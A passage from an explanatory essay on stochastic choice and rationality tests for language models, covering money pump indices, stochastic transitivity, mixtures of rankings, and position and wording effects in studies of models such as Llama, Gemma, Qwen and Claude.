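If the scale of the noise changes with the price, the choice probabilities can have a positive TMP even though the fixed part of the utility stays the same. Suppose the item is always worth $1 on average, but the noise has scale 1 when the price is $0.50 and scale 0.2 when the price is $0.70, perhaps because the second prompt is clearer. The model then buys 62% of the time at the lower price and 82% of the time at the higher one, which gives a positive TMP. For a language model, this could happen if κ differs between prompts.

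A TMP of zero is also only limited evidence for random utility. Rockafellar's theorem, which *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) extends to a wider class of functions, establishes that choices satisfy cyclical monotonicity if and only if they fit the slopes of some convex function. That function need not come from noisy utilities. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) derives the same relation between slopes and probabilities for a chooser who selects the probabilities directly, trading off expected utility against a penalty that depends on them.

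Experimenters often have to estimate the probabilities. Buchanan and Foster asked the closed models most questions 20 to 50 times. With 20 draws and a true probability of 60%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the model could easily appear to buy more often at a slightly higher price. The TMP cannot be negative, so when its true value is zero, these errors can only push the estimate up.

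Melo and colleagues deal with this by testing whether violations are larger than sampling error would explain. They applied the test to people playing variants of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The test rejected the model of noisy players when the data were pooled, but for more than half of the individual players it did not. Melo and colleagues attribute this to differences between players, but part of the reason may be that the pooled data contain many more choices, which makes small violations easier to detect.

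### A consumer with two utility functions

Echenique and colleagues (2011) consider a consumer who uses one utility function for some purchases and a different one for others. They argue that such a consumer has a positive money pump index even if prices change very little, and that the index is larger when the purchases made under the two functions differ more. On this view, the index also measures how unstable the consumer's preferences are.

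Suppose a shopper has $10 for each trip and sometimes spends 80% of it on soup and 20% on ice cream, and at other times does the reverse. Each rule maximises a utility function. On the first trip both goods cost $1, and the shopper is in the mood for soup. On the second trip, soup costs $0.90 and ice cream costs $1.10, and the shopper is in the mood for ice cream:

| Trip | Soup bought | Ice cream bought | Cost of the other trip's bundle |
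|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | $9.49 |
| 2 | 2.22 | 7.27 | $9.40 |

Each bundle would have been cheaper on the other trip, so the purchases violate WARP. The MPI is about 5.5%. It would be 1.5% if the two rules were more similar, with 60% of the money going to the favourite good instead of 80%.

In general, the profit is (p′ − p)·(x′ − x), where p and x are the prices and bundle on one trip, and p′ and x′ are those on the other. When the price change is small, x′ is close to the bundle that would be chosen under the second utility function at the original prices. The profit is then roughly the price change times the difference in bundles due to tastes.

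This formula also shows why the MPI is an unreliable measure of instability. Halving the price changes in the example roughly halves the MPI, to 2.9%, although the shopper's tastes are just as unstable. If soup had become more expensive on the second trip and ice cream cheaper, there would have been no violation. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that direction matters by requiring prices to rise, on the whole, for the goods that the second function favours. A low MPI is therefore good evidence of stable preferences only if prices varied enough, and in directions that would have exposed a change.

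The same argument applies to a language model that draws a new utility function for each answer. Suppose the item in the buy-or-not example is worth nothing to the model in half of the draws and $2 in the other half. The model always makes the best choice under the function it has drawn, so it buys half the time at either price, and its choice probabilities have a TMP of zero. Its purchases have a long-run TMP of $0.25 per period, because it declines to buy at the low price in a quarter of all periods and buys at the high price in another quarter.

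### Error, changing taste or indifference

The same ε can stand for different things. Chiong and Shum use it for anything the researcher can't observe that affects how much the chooser values an option. Melo and colleagues introduce it to model players' "mistakes", although Matthew Shum is an author of both papers. *Discrete choice prox-functions on the simplex* (2019) combines the two ideas, describing a rational decision-maker who is prone to random errors.

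Whether correcting a model's choices helps the buyer can depend on how we interpret the noise. Suppose we correct the model in the original buy-or-not example so that it always buys at $0.50 and never at $1.50. If the item is always worth $1 and the noise is an error, the correction gains $0.19 per period, which is the long-run TMP. But if ε is a real change in what the item is worth, the correction loses about $0.47 per period, because it makes the model buy when the item is worth less than $0.50 and stops it from buying when the item is worth more than $1.50.

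We can't tell from the probabilities which is right, because they are the same in both cases. Limited attention is another possible explanation. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) proves that random utility models are equivalent to models in which people choose how much attention to pay to the options. Such a person could have stable tastes and still choose differently each time, because finding out exactly what each option is worth would take too much effort.

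For a language model, the software generates the sampling noise without any information about the user, so the noise can't reflect a change in what the user needs. If the user values the item at $1 every day, a model that declines it at 50 cents has made a mistake on the user's behalf. I think error is therefore the best interpretation of the noise when we're measuring how well a model shops for someone.

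It is less clear what we can infer from the noise about the model's own preferences, meaning only the patterns in its choices. The model was trained on text by many people with different tastes. A 62% chance of buying could reflect that variety, in which case a single value of $1 with noise around it may not describe anyone's preferences.

Indifference explains much less, because no single value makes a model indifferent at both prices. A model that values the item at exactly 50 cents may buy or decline at that price, but it should never buy at $1.50. Indifference also predicts a sudden change, since the same model should always buy at 40 cents. With logistic noise, the 10-cent discount raises the probability of buying only from 62% to 65%.

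A preferential gap, of the kind Thornley describes, could cover both prices. For instance, the model might have no preference between the item and any amount from 40 cents to $1.60. Random choices within that range wouldn't go against its preferences, even though an arbitrageur could profit from them. But a gap alone doesn't explain why the model buys more often when the price is lower.

### What temperature zero removes

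At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score. If the item is worth $1 in every prompt, the model always buys at $0.50 and never at $1.50, so the TMP falls to zero. Lowering the temperature only partway has much of the same effect. In the original example, halving the noise reduces the long-run TMP from $0.19 to $0.13 per period, and cutting the noise to a tenth reduces the TMP to about a third of a cent.

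The distinction between draws and probabilities also disappears, because every probability is zero or one (apart from ties). Any remaining money pump must come from differences between prompts or from a change in the value of a dollar.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a model's scores consistent across prompts, so its choices can still form a cycle. Suppose each label is a single token and, at temperature 1, the model is more likely than not to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. At temperature zero it will make those three choices every time, so a trader can exploit the cycle without waiting for a favourable draw.

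Information about the strength of the preference also disappears. A choice that the model would make 51% of the time at temperature 1 looks the same as one that it would make 99% of the time. This matters when the wording of a prompt slightly changes the scores. Suppose that half of the prompts use a wording that adds 0.6 to the score for buying, and the other half use a wording that subtracts 0.6, at both prices. With the item worth $1 and a dollar worth one unit of score, the gap between the scores for buying and declining is as follows:

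| Price | Favourable wording | Unfavourable wording |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| $1.50 | 0.1 | −1.1 |

At temperature zero, the model buys whenever the gap is positive, so the wording, not the price, determines every purchase. The long-run TMP is $0.25 per period. At temperature 1, it is about $0.19, because the model makes the better choice almost half the time when the gap is 0.1 in either direction.

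## Noise around one ranking, or several rankings

Suppose a language model answers questions about each pair of three laptops many times. It picks A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. The majority choices form the familiar cycle, yet the model may have followed a transitive ranking every time it answered. This happens if it has three rankings and uses each of them a third of the time:

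| Ranking, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |

Condorcet described this pattern in 1785 for three voters with different rankings. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example with one person. Three times a week, a student lets his adviser choose between two meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each 20 times out of 30. She explains that she always chooses the place closer to where she is teaching, and that she teaches in a different building each day.

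An experimenter who kept only the majority choices would record a cycle here and might calculate how much money a trader could make from it, even though the adviser's preferences were not cyclic on any day.

### Weak transitivity and the triangle inequality

Let P(A, B) be the probability of choosing A over B when the chooser must pick one. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that, for any three options, if P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A, C) is too. It holds when a single ranking, with ties allowed, agrees with the majority choice in every pair. It therefore fits a model that has one ranking and sometimes makes mistakes, as long as the model is right more often than not. Condorcet's example violates it because P(A, C) is only 1/3.

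The *triangle inequality* suits a mixture of rankings. It requires that, for any three options,

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

Every mixture satisfies this because every single ranking does. Under a single ranking, each probability is 0 or 1, so the left side could be greater than 1 only if the ranking put A above B and B above C but not A above C, which no ranking does. A mixture's probabilities are averages over its rankings, so its left side is an average of numbers that are never above 1. In Condorcet's example, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1.

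Since P(A, C) is 1 − P(C, A), we can also write the condition as

P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2.

A mixture therefore can't produce a cycle in which the model makes every choice more than two thirds of the time. With up to five options, if every triangle inequality holds, some mixture of rankings produces the probabilities. With six or more options, further conditions must also hold.

Choices can also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a second adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. The ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 1. If this adviser went to the nearest place each day, they would choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

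### Strong transitivity and identical noise

Under *strong stochastic transitivity*, if P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A, C) must be at least as large as the larger of the two.

This follows if each option has a fixed score and the chooser adds noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every option. The probability of choosing A over B then depends only on the gap between their scores, and a larger gap never lowers it. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, derives the condition from a model of this kind. With logit noise, the odds multiply, so a model that chooses A over B and B over C 70% of the time each (odds of 7 to 3) should choose A over C at odds of 49 to 9, or about 84% of the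 time.

Random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity when their noise is independent and identically distributed. Chawla and colleagues have these models in mind when they write that all random utility models satisfy it. Economists use "random utility model" more broadly to include mixtures of rankings, and Condorcet's mixture violates even weak stochastic transitivity.

Independence alone does not guarantee the strong condition either. Suppose B always scores 1 and C always scores 0, while A scores 3 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. B always beats C, and A beats each of them 60% of the time, but the strong condition would require A to beat C every time.

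| P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(A, C) | Weak | Strong | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Fails | Fails | Holds |

Sensible choosers can easily violate the strong condition when some options are similar. Suppose a buyer finds it hard to decide between two very different laptops and picks the first 55% of the time. The buyer will almost always choose the first laptop with a free mouse over the same laptop without one. But the mouse barely affects the choice between the two laptops, so the buyer might choose the first laptop with its mouse over the second 56% of the time. The strong condition would require that figure to be almost 100%.

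*Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review which concluded that there was plenty of evidence that people violate strong stochastic transitivity but little evidence that they violate the weak form.

When a language model answers with a single token, sampling from the softmax probabilities is equivalent to adding independent, identically distributed noise to each option's score. The strong condition therefore holds if each option has the same score, on the same scale, in every pair. If the condition fails, the scores or their scale must change between pairs, or the model must have introduced randomness before the answer, for example by sampling its reasoning.

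### Tversky's gamblers

In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) trace both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture of rankings to Block and Marschak's *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959). Tversky used weak stochastic transitivity, counting someone as preferring one option to another if they chose it more than half the time. He argued that inconsistency alone could not explain violations of it.

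Tversky's main experiment used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. From each gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. Tversky displayed the chances as black sectors on a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. He expected some people to choose between neighboring gambles by the size of the prize, and between the two extremes by the chance of winning.

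Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and kept the eight who seemed to choose in this way. Over five weeks, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One student picked the gamble with the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time for each pair of neighbors, but only 15% of the time for the two extremes. Six of the eight violated the weak condition, and his statistical test rejected it for five of them.

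Regenwetter and colleagues object that such a violation doesn't show that anyone had cyclic preferences, because a mixture of rankings can produce it. They also point out that Tversky's test used the wrong statistical distribution, and that when Iverson and Falmagne corrected the analysis in 1985, only one violation remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the triangle inequalities on the same data. Six students' choices violated at least one inequality, but only one student's violations were statistically significant. They also ran a similar experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. One student violated the inequalities significantly, in two of the sets.

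These results are weaker evidence for mixtures than they may seem. For the student described above, the left side of one triangle inequality is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15, or 1.15. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error is about 0.17, so even a fairly large violation could be due to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test would detect 77% of violations, but this is an average over sets of probabilities picked at random from all those that no mixture can produce. A person who followed Tversky's rule imperfectly might be harder to detect. Language model researchers can avoid this problem by asking each question hundreds of times.

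### Ten Llama models

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave gambles of this kind to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which Meta released in 2023 and 2024. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and five were chat or instruct versions, trained further to answer users. The largest had 70 billion parameters, and none was a current flagship model.

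The experiment used three sets of gambles from Tversky's paper and two from a later study, with five gambles in each set. The models saw every pair in both orders and in six formats. The formats gave chances as fractions or percentages, and prizes as plain numbers, with a dollar sign, or with the word "dollars". With ten random seeds, this came to 60,000 choices. The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason first.

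Song and colleagues calculated 600 Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For each combination of model, gamble set and format, they tested weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings, each against a hypothesis that allows any choice probabilities. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors were below 0.316, their threshold for substantial evidence against transitivity. Ten of these were evidence against a mixture of rankings, and one was evidence against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

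This does not establish that the base models had transitive preferences. Song and colleagues combined the answers for the two orders, so a model that always picked the first gamble, whatever the two gambles were, would have a choice probability of exactly 50% for every pair. That would satisfy both conditions.

A model with no preferences, choosing each option in a pair half the time, would even appear to support a mixture of rankings. With five options, a mixture can produce only about 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities, so the largest possible Bayes factor in its favor is about 20. Choice probabilities of 50% lie well inside that 5%, and 20 answers per pair would be enough to bring the Bayes factor close to its maximum. The Bayes factor for the weak condition would be about 1, because tiny deviations from 50% are enough to violate that condition. Song and colleagues found that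 the base models' choices consistently favored the mixture, as we would also expect if the models had no preferences among the gambles.

### Testing one ranking with fifty items

Chawla and colleagues tested seven newer open-weight models, though again no current flagships: DeepSeek-R1 14B, gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. In each of four tasks, the models compared all pairs of 50 items. They chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should kill, the larger of two US cities, and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. The last two tasks have correct answers.

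To measure how far the choices departed from strong stochastic transitivity, Chawla and colleagues first ordered the items by their average win rate against all the others, known as the Borda count. For every three items i, j and k in that order, they calculated the shortfall

max(max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik, 0),

where p_ij is the share of answers that favored i over j. The second adviser's probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 give a shortfall of 0.2. The *deficit* is the average shortfall over all triples, of which there are 19,600.

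Sampling error creates some deficit even if the model has one ranking with independent, identical noise. A simulation estimated how much. It used a fitted curve that gives the probability of choosing i over j as a function of the difference in their Borda counts. The curve could have any shape that passed through 50% at zero and never fell as the difference grew. The simulation drew 1,000 datasets from this curve to check how often the simulated deficit was at least as large as the real one.

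They repeated the test separately for each of the four wordings and two orders, so that pooling different prompts couldn't cause a violation. In all 27 combinations of model and task they report, the deficit was significantly larger than in the simulations. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. With so many triples, a violation can be statistically significant and still too small to matter, as Qwen's was on city populations.

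The larger violations are good evidence against one ranking with independent, identical noise. But rejecting that narrow hypothesis does not establish that a model has several rankings, or even that its majority choices form a cycle. Each item in the moral task combines a type of person with a crossing signal, so some pairs differ only in whether the same type of person is crossing legally, like the laptop with and without a mouse. A model with one ranking could answer these pairs very consistently and be much less certain about others, which would produce a deficit.

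The option labels are another possible cause. Chawla and colleagues labeled the options with random letters, but their algorithm draws two letters for each pair of items and reuses them in all of that pair's prompts. If a model tends to pick the letter M, the item labeled M has an advantage every time the question is repeated. They didn't test separately for this effect. Drawing new letters for every question would largely average it out.

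### How many rankings fit

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. Each ranking gives every item a score and has logit noise. The mixture also includes some probability that the model ignores the scores and picks at random, because language models sometimes say they are doing this. The fitting method favors few rankings unless the data support more.

They report the effective number of rankings, which takes account of how often the model uses each one. Two rankings used equally often count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. An asterisk marks fits that converged poorly:

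| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

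Some of the larger numbers are also doubtful. When Chawla and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, it worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five. The values of 4.89 and 4.86 are close to the maximum of five, so the method may have used every available ranking to approximate a pattern that is not a mixture of rankings.

In eight of the 28 cases, a single ranking fits best. One of them is Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, although its choices there failed the test for a single ranking with independent, identical noise. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives is a clearer example, because it has one of the largest excess deficits, at 7.7 percentage points, yet the method finds only one ranking. Something other than a mixture of rankings must explain most of the inconsistency in these cases.

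The best evidence for mixtures comes from predictions. Chawla and colleagues hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture to the rest, and predicted the hidden answers. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest improvements on half-lives and moral dilemmas. It did little or no better on jokes and city populations, even though the method found several rankings for most models. They compared the mixture only with single-ranking models, and acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from one ranking with correlated noise, which similar options would produce.

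### What a trader can take from a mixture

Suppose the model with Condorcet's three rankings has laptop A and will pay a dollar for any swap its current ranking favors. A trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and repeats any offer the model refuses. The trader's earnings depend on when the model changes rankings.

If the model draws a new ranking for every offer, it accepts each one with probability 2/3. The trader then needs 4.5 offers on average to complete the cycle and earns three dollars, or about 67 cents per offer. If the model instead keeps one ranking throughout a conversation, the trader can't complete the cycle. A model that ranks the laptops A, B, C refuses to trade, one that ranks them C, A, B pays a dollar for C, and one that ranks them B, C, A pays two dollars and ends up with B. Each finishes the conversation with the laptop it ranks highest. But the ranking may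 change in the next conversation, so the trader still earns a dollar per conversation on average.

A trader can make money without a cycle if the model's choice between two laptops varies. If the model prefers A to B two times in three, the trader can swap the two back and forth. A round trip again takes 4.5 offers on average but earns only two dollars, or about 44 cents per offer. The trader earns the same whether the reversals come from a second ranking or from noise around the first, provided the model is willing to pay for each swap.

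A common way to make a language model more reliable is to sample many answers and take the majority. If the model has one ranking with noise around it, this removes nearly all the reversals. With Condorcet's mixture, it makes the problem worse. The majority favors every swap in the cycle, so the model accepts every offer, and the trader's income rises from 67 cents to a dollar per offer. For such a model, it would be better to use one ranking throughout, for example by stating the user's priorities in every prompt.

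### Several preferences or one process

The adviser follows one rule, which is to go to the nearest meeting place. The rule gives her three rankings of the places, depending on where she is, but it would be odd to call these conflicting preferences. Once the student knows where she is teaching, he can predict every choice.

Chawla and colleagues prefer to think of a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", a collection of perspectives absorbed from many authors during training. This view is easiest to accept when each ranking makes sense on its own. They fitted the same mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas and found that 59% followed a ranking that favors children and pregnant women, while 26% followed one that favors people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Different people gave these answers, so a mixture is a natural description. The two rankings for Gemma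 3 12B are harder to interpret, since one of them favors sparing pregnant women but sacrificing a child in a stroller.

The factual tasks are also a reason for caution. DeepSeek-R1 14B appears to have several rankings of US cities by population. Two of them place Denver third and the most common one places it 41st, when it is actually 19th. It would be wrong to call these different values. Chawla and colleagues describe them as structured confusion, and accept that such confusion can produce several rankings. If confusion about a city's population can look like a mixture of rankings, so can confusion about a moral dilemma, where we have no correct answer to check against.

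We also can't recover the rankings from choice probabilities alone. If a model chooses each of three laptops over each of the others half the time, it may be alternating between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, alternating between B, A, C and C, A, B, or picking at random. The fitting method has to rely on its assumptions about scores and noise to decide between them. Because each question is a separate prompt, the experiment never shows whether the model used the same ranking for several answers.

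Whether a model can switch between rankings from one draw to the next depends on how it produces its answer. If it reasons first, its sampled reasoning could select a ranking by raising one consideration and not another, much as the adviser's timetable selects a building. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for such patterns in the reasoning text. If the model answers immediately with one token, it can't switch this way because no earlier random step could select a ranking. Several rankings may still be a useful summary of how its scores vary between pairs.

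In that case, the pair may determine which consideration matters, as it did for Tversky's students. One of them explained that he went by the prize when two gambles were close together and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. This is a single process that depends on the context, and someone who followed it perfectly would choose in a cycle every time. The three probabilities around the cycle would add to 3, which is more than any mixture of rankings allows.

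Researchers could search data like those of Chawla and colleagues for triples whose sum exceeds 2 by more than sampling error can explain. Any such triple would rule out every mixture of rankings, however many it contained, as long as the model drew its rankings with the same probabilities for every pair. A sum below 2 would leave both explanations open.

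## Order, wording and menu effects

Tversky's student changed his rule when the gambles changed, but a language model may change its choice among the same options because the prompt lists them in a different order or describes them in different words. Economists call such a feature of the presentation a *frame*.

Suppose a model's score for laptop x is 0.3 higher than its score for laptop y, and the laptop that comes first in the prompt gets another 0.5. At temperature 1, the model chooses as follows:

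| Listed first | Score of x minus score of y | Chance of choosing x | Choice at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | 69% | x |
| y | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 45% | y |

In either order, the model favours the laptop that comes first. Increasing the number of draws in each order from 20 to 2,000 reduces the standard errors of the percentages from about 11 points to about 1 point, but the 24-point difference between the orders remains. Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling noise, but the model then always chooses the laptop that comes first.

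Researchers who fit a random utility model can easily mistake a frame effect for noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this point about the people whose ratings developers use to train language models. If a rater prefers answer A to answer B in 75% of contexts, the rater may have a real but weak preference, or may be responding to wording or order, an effect the language model should not learn.

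Frames also differ from noise in that a trader can control them, for example by choosing which laptop to mention first. Suppose, as before, that the model pays a dollar for any swap it favours, and that the trader always lists the laptop on offer first. At temperature 1, the trader earns about 61 cents per offer by swapping x and y back and forth, compared with 49 cents if order had no effect. At temperature zero, the trader earns a dollar on every offer, whereas without the order effect the model would keep x once it had it and the trading would stop.

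### Correcting for position

An experimenter can separate the preference from the position effect by asking the question in both orders. If x's score minus y's is 0.8 when x comes first and −0.2 when y does, the preference for x is the average, 0.3. Buchanan and Foster instead record the first option's score minus the second's, which gives 0.8 when x comes first and 0.2 when y does. On their scale, the preference for x is half the difference between the two numbers, and the position effect is half their sum, 0.5.

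Averaging the percentages is less reliable. In this example it gives 57%, which matches a gap of 0.3. But if the first position were worth 5 instead of 0.5, the model would pick the first laptop about 99% of the time in either order, and the average would be 50.2%. The model would look indifferent, although its preference for x hadn't changed.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports an order effect in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, when choosing between a short-term and a long-term reward. With time horizons of one to five years, reversing the order of the options changed the share of long-term choices by up to 100 percentage points, whether the later reward was $100,000 or $500,000. Pooling the two orders could have made the model seem undecided.

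Position effects that hide a preference are a particular problem with closed models, where the experimenter often sees only the sampled choices. If a model picks the laptop listed first 20 times out of 20 in both orders, the position effect must be larger than the preference, but the answers don't show which laptop the model prefers.

The correction also assumes that the first position adds the same amount for both laptops. If it adds 0.5 for x and 0.9 for y, the corrected preference is 0.1, not 0.3. Two measurements are only enough to estimate two numbers, so they can't test this assumption.

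### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster used mirrored orders to test whether twelve models, answering without reasoning, had stable preferences between investment portfolios. Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. After the position correction, every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. The other results were less uniform. In each column of this table, 1 is a perfect score:

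| Model | Identical options | Transitivity | Irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
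| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

The transitivity score is the share of tests in which a model that favoured portfolio A over B and B over C also favoured A over C. Scores range from 0.857 to 1.000. The paper's text gives the lowest as 0.957, but that figure leaves out Claude 4.5 Haiku. A model that answered at random would pass about half the time, so these scores are high, even allowing for the third of comparisons that were easy because one portfolio was better on both counts.

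However, the scores describe preferences after the position correction, and a person using the model sees only one order. Suppose a model's scores for laptops x, y and z are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the first position again adds 0.5. The corrected preferences are transitive, but the position effect is larger than any difference between the scores. A trader can therefore get the model to choose y over x, z over y and x over z by listing the intended choice first each time. The diagnostic is good evidence that these models have an ordering underneath the position effect, but it doesn't show that their choices are safe from a money pump.

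### What the first position is worth

Buchanan and Foster tested how the models treat identical options by offering each of 170 portfolios against itself. An even split between the labels scores 1, a 75–25 split scores 0.5, and always choosing the same label scores 0. The scores ranged from 0.000 for three models to 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the twelve models scored below 0.1, which means they nearly always chose the same label.

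Buchanan and Foster rightly argue that position bias between identical portfolios costs the investor nothing, but position also affects choices between different portfolios. They showed seven open-weight models each pair in both orders and checked how often a model chose the same position both times, which means that position decided the choice, not content. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios were about equally good.

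We can express the position effect in points of return by dividing it by κ, the amount by which one percentage point of return raises a model's score. On the menus used to estimate risk aversion, listing a portfolio first raised its score as much as about 4.5 extra points of return for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.7 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemma 4 31B slightly favoured the second position, by 0.4 points. Llama 3.1 8B looks the least biased in the table but has the largest bias in points of return. It splits its choices fairly evenly between identical portfolios because its scores barely respond to anything, including returns.

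These prices are averages, and the position effect varies a lot between menus. For Qwen 3 8B, it changed sign when Buchanan and Foster drew the menus at random. For Gemma 4 31B, a score of 0.000 on identical portfolios implies a gap of more than 10 between the labels, yet the average effect on the estimation menus was about 0.6. Each pair therefore needs its own mirrored version, because an experimenter can't measure position bias once on identical options and subtract it everywhere else.

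### Adding an option nobody should want

Under the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, adding a third option doesn't change the odds of choosing the first over the second. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) describes this as the best-known consequence of Luce's choice axiom, and notes that people violate it too. In the standard example, a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. If the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise the same, independence implies that the commuter will choose each of the three a third of the time. More plausibly, the commuter still drives half the time and splits the other half evenly between the buses. The odds of car to red bus then change from 1:1 to 2:1, even though the commuter hasn't made a mistake.

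Buchanan and Foster avoided this difficulty by adding a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others, so nobody who likes returns and dislikes risk should want it. For example, if A offers a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, and B offers 12% with 20%, then C might offer 4% with 25%.

Softmax sampling guarantees independence within a single prompt, so any change in the odds between A and B must come from a change in their scores when C joins the prompt. The index in the table is 2/(1 + r), where r is the factor by which the odds change. The highest score, 0.920, corresponds to a factor of about 1.17, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of 15.

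This index has the same weakness as the one for identical options, because a model whose scores barely respond to returns will do well on it. Dividing the change in scores by κ, as before, roughly converts it into points of return. The unwanted portfolio shifted Gemma 4's preference by about 1.8 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by about 4.2. On this measure, the best and worst models in the table change places.

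The index can be misleading because it can worsen even when the menu effect shrinks. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen utility function, partly by penalising answers that changed with order or with an irrelevant third option. Both copies scored above 0.98 on identical options. One copy's scores responded about 19 times as strongly to returns as the original model's, so the menu effect fell from about 4.2 points of return to 0.6. Yet that copy scored 0.800 on irrelevant alternatives, compared with 0.920 for the original model.

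If the odds of the model choosing A over B fall from 10:1 to 2:1, it still usually picks A. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not. Menu effects therefore matter most when the model values two options about equally, and when a researcher uses choice probabilities to estimate how much the model values something.

### Changing the words

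Buchanan and Foster also gave the open-weight models two other versions of the prompt, a compact list and a neutral rewording. All seven models remained risk averse, but some became much less so. Llama 3.1 8B's responses to the original wording implied that an increase in standard deviation from 10% to 20% was as bad as losing 2.7 points of return, but its responses to the compact list implied that it was only as bad as losing 0.05 points. A trader could use the compact list to sell this model a riskier portfolio with 1.5 points more return, and then use the original wording to get it to switch back. Gemma 4 31B's risk aversion hardly changed with the wording.

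Larger studies have also found strong effects. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) pooled answers from several model families and found that a logically equivalent rewording raised the share choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that, in Gemma 4, the way the prompt presented a source had about four times as much effect as the order.

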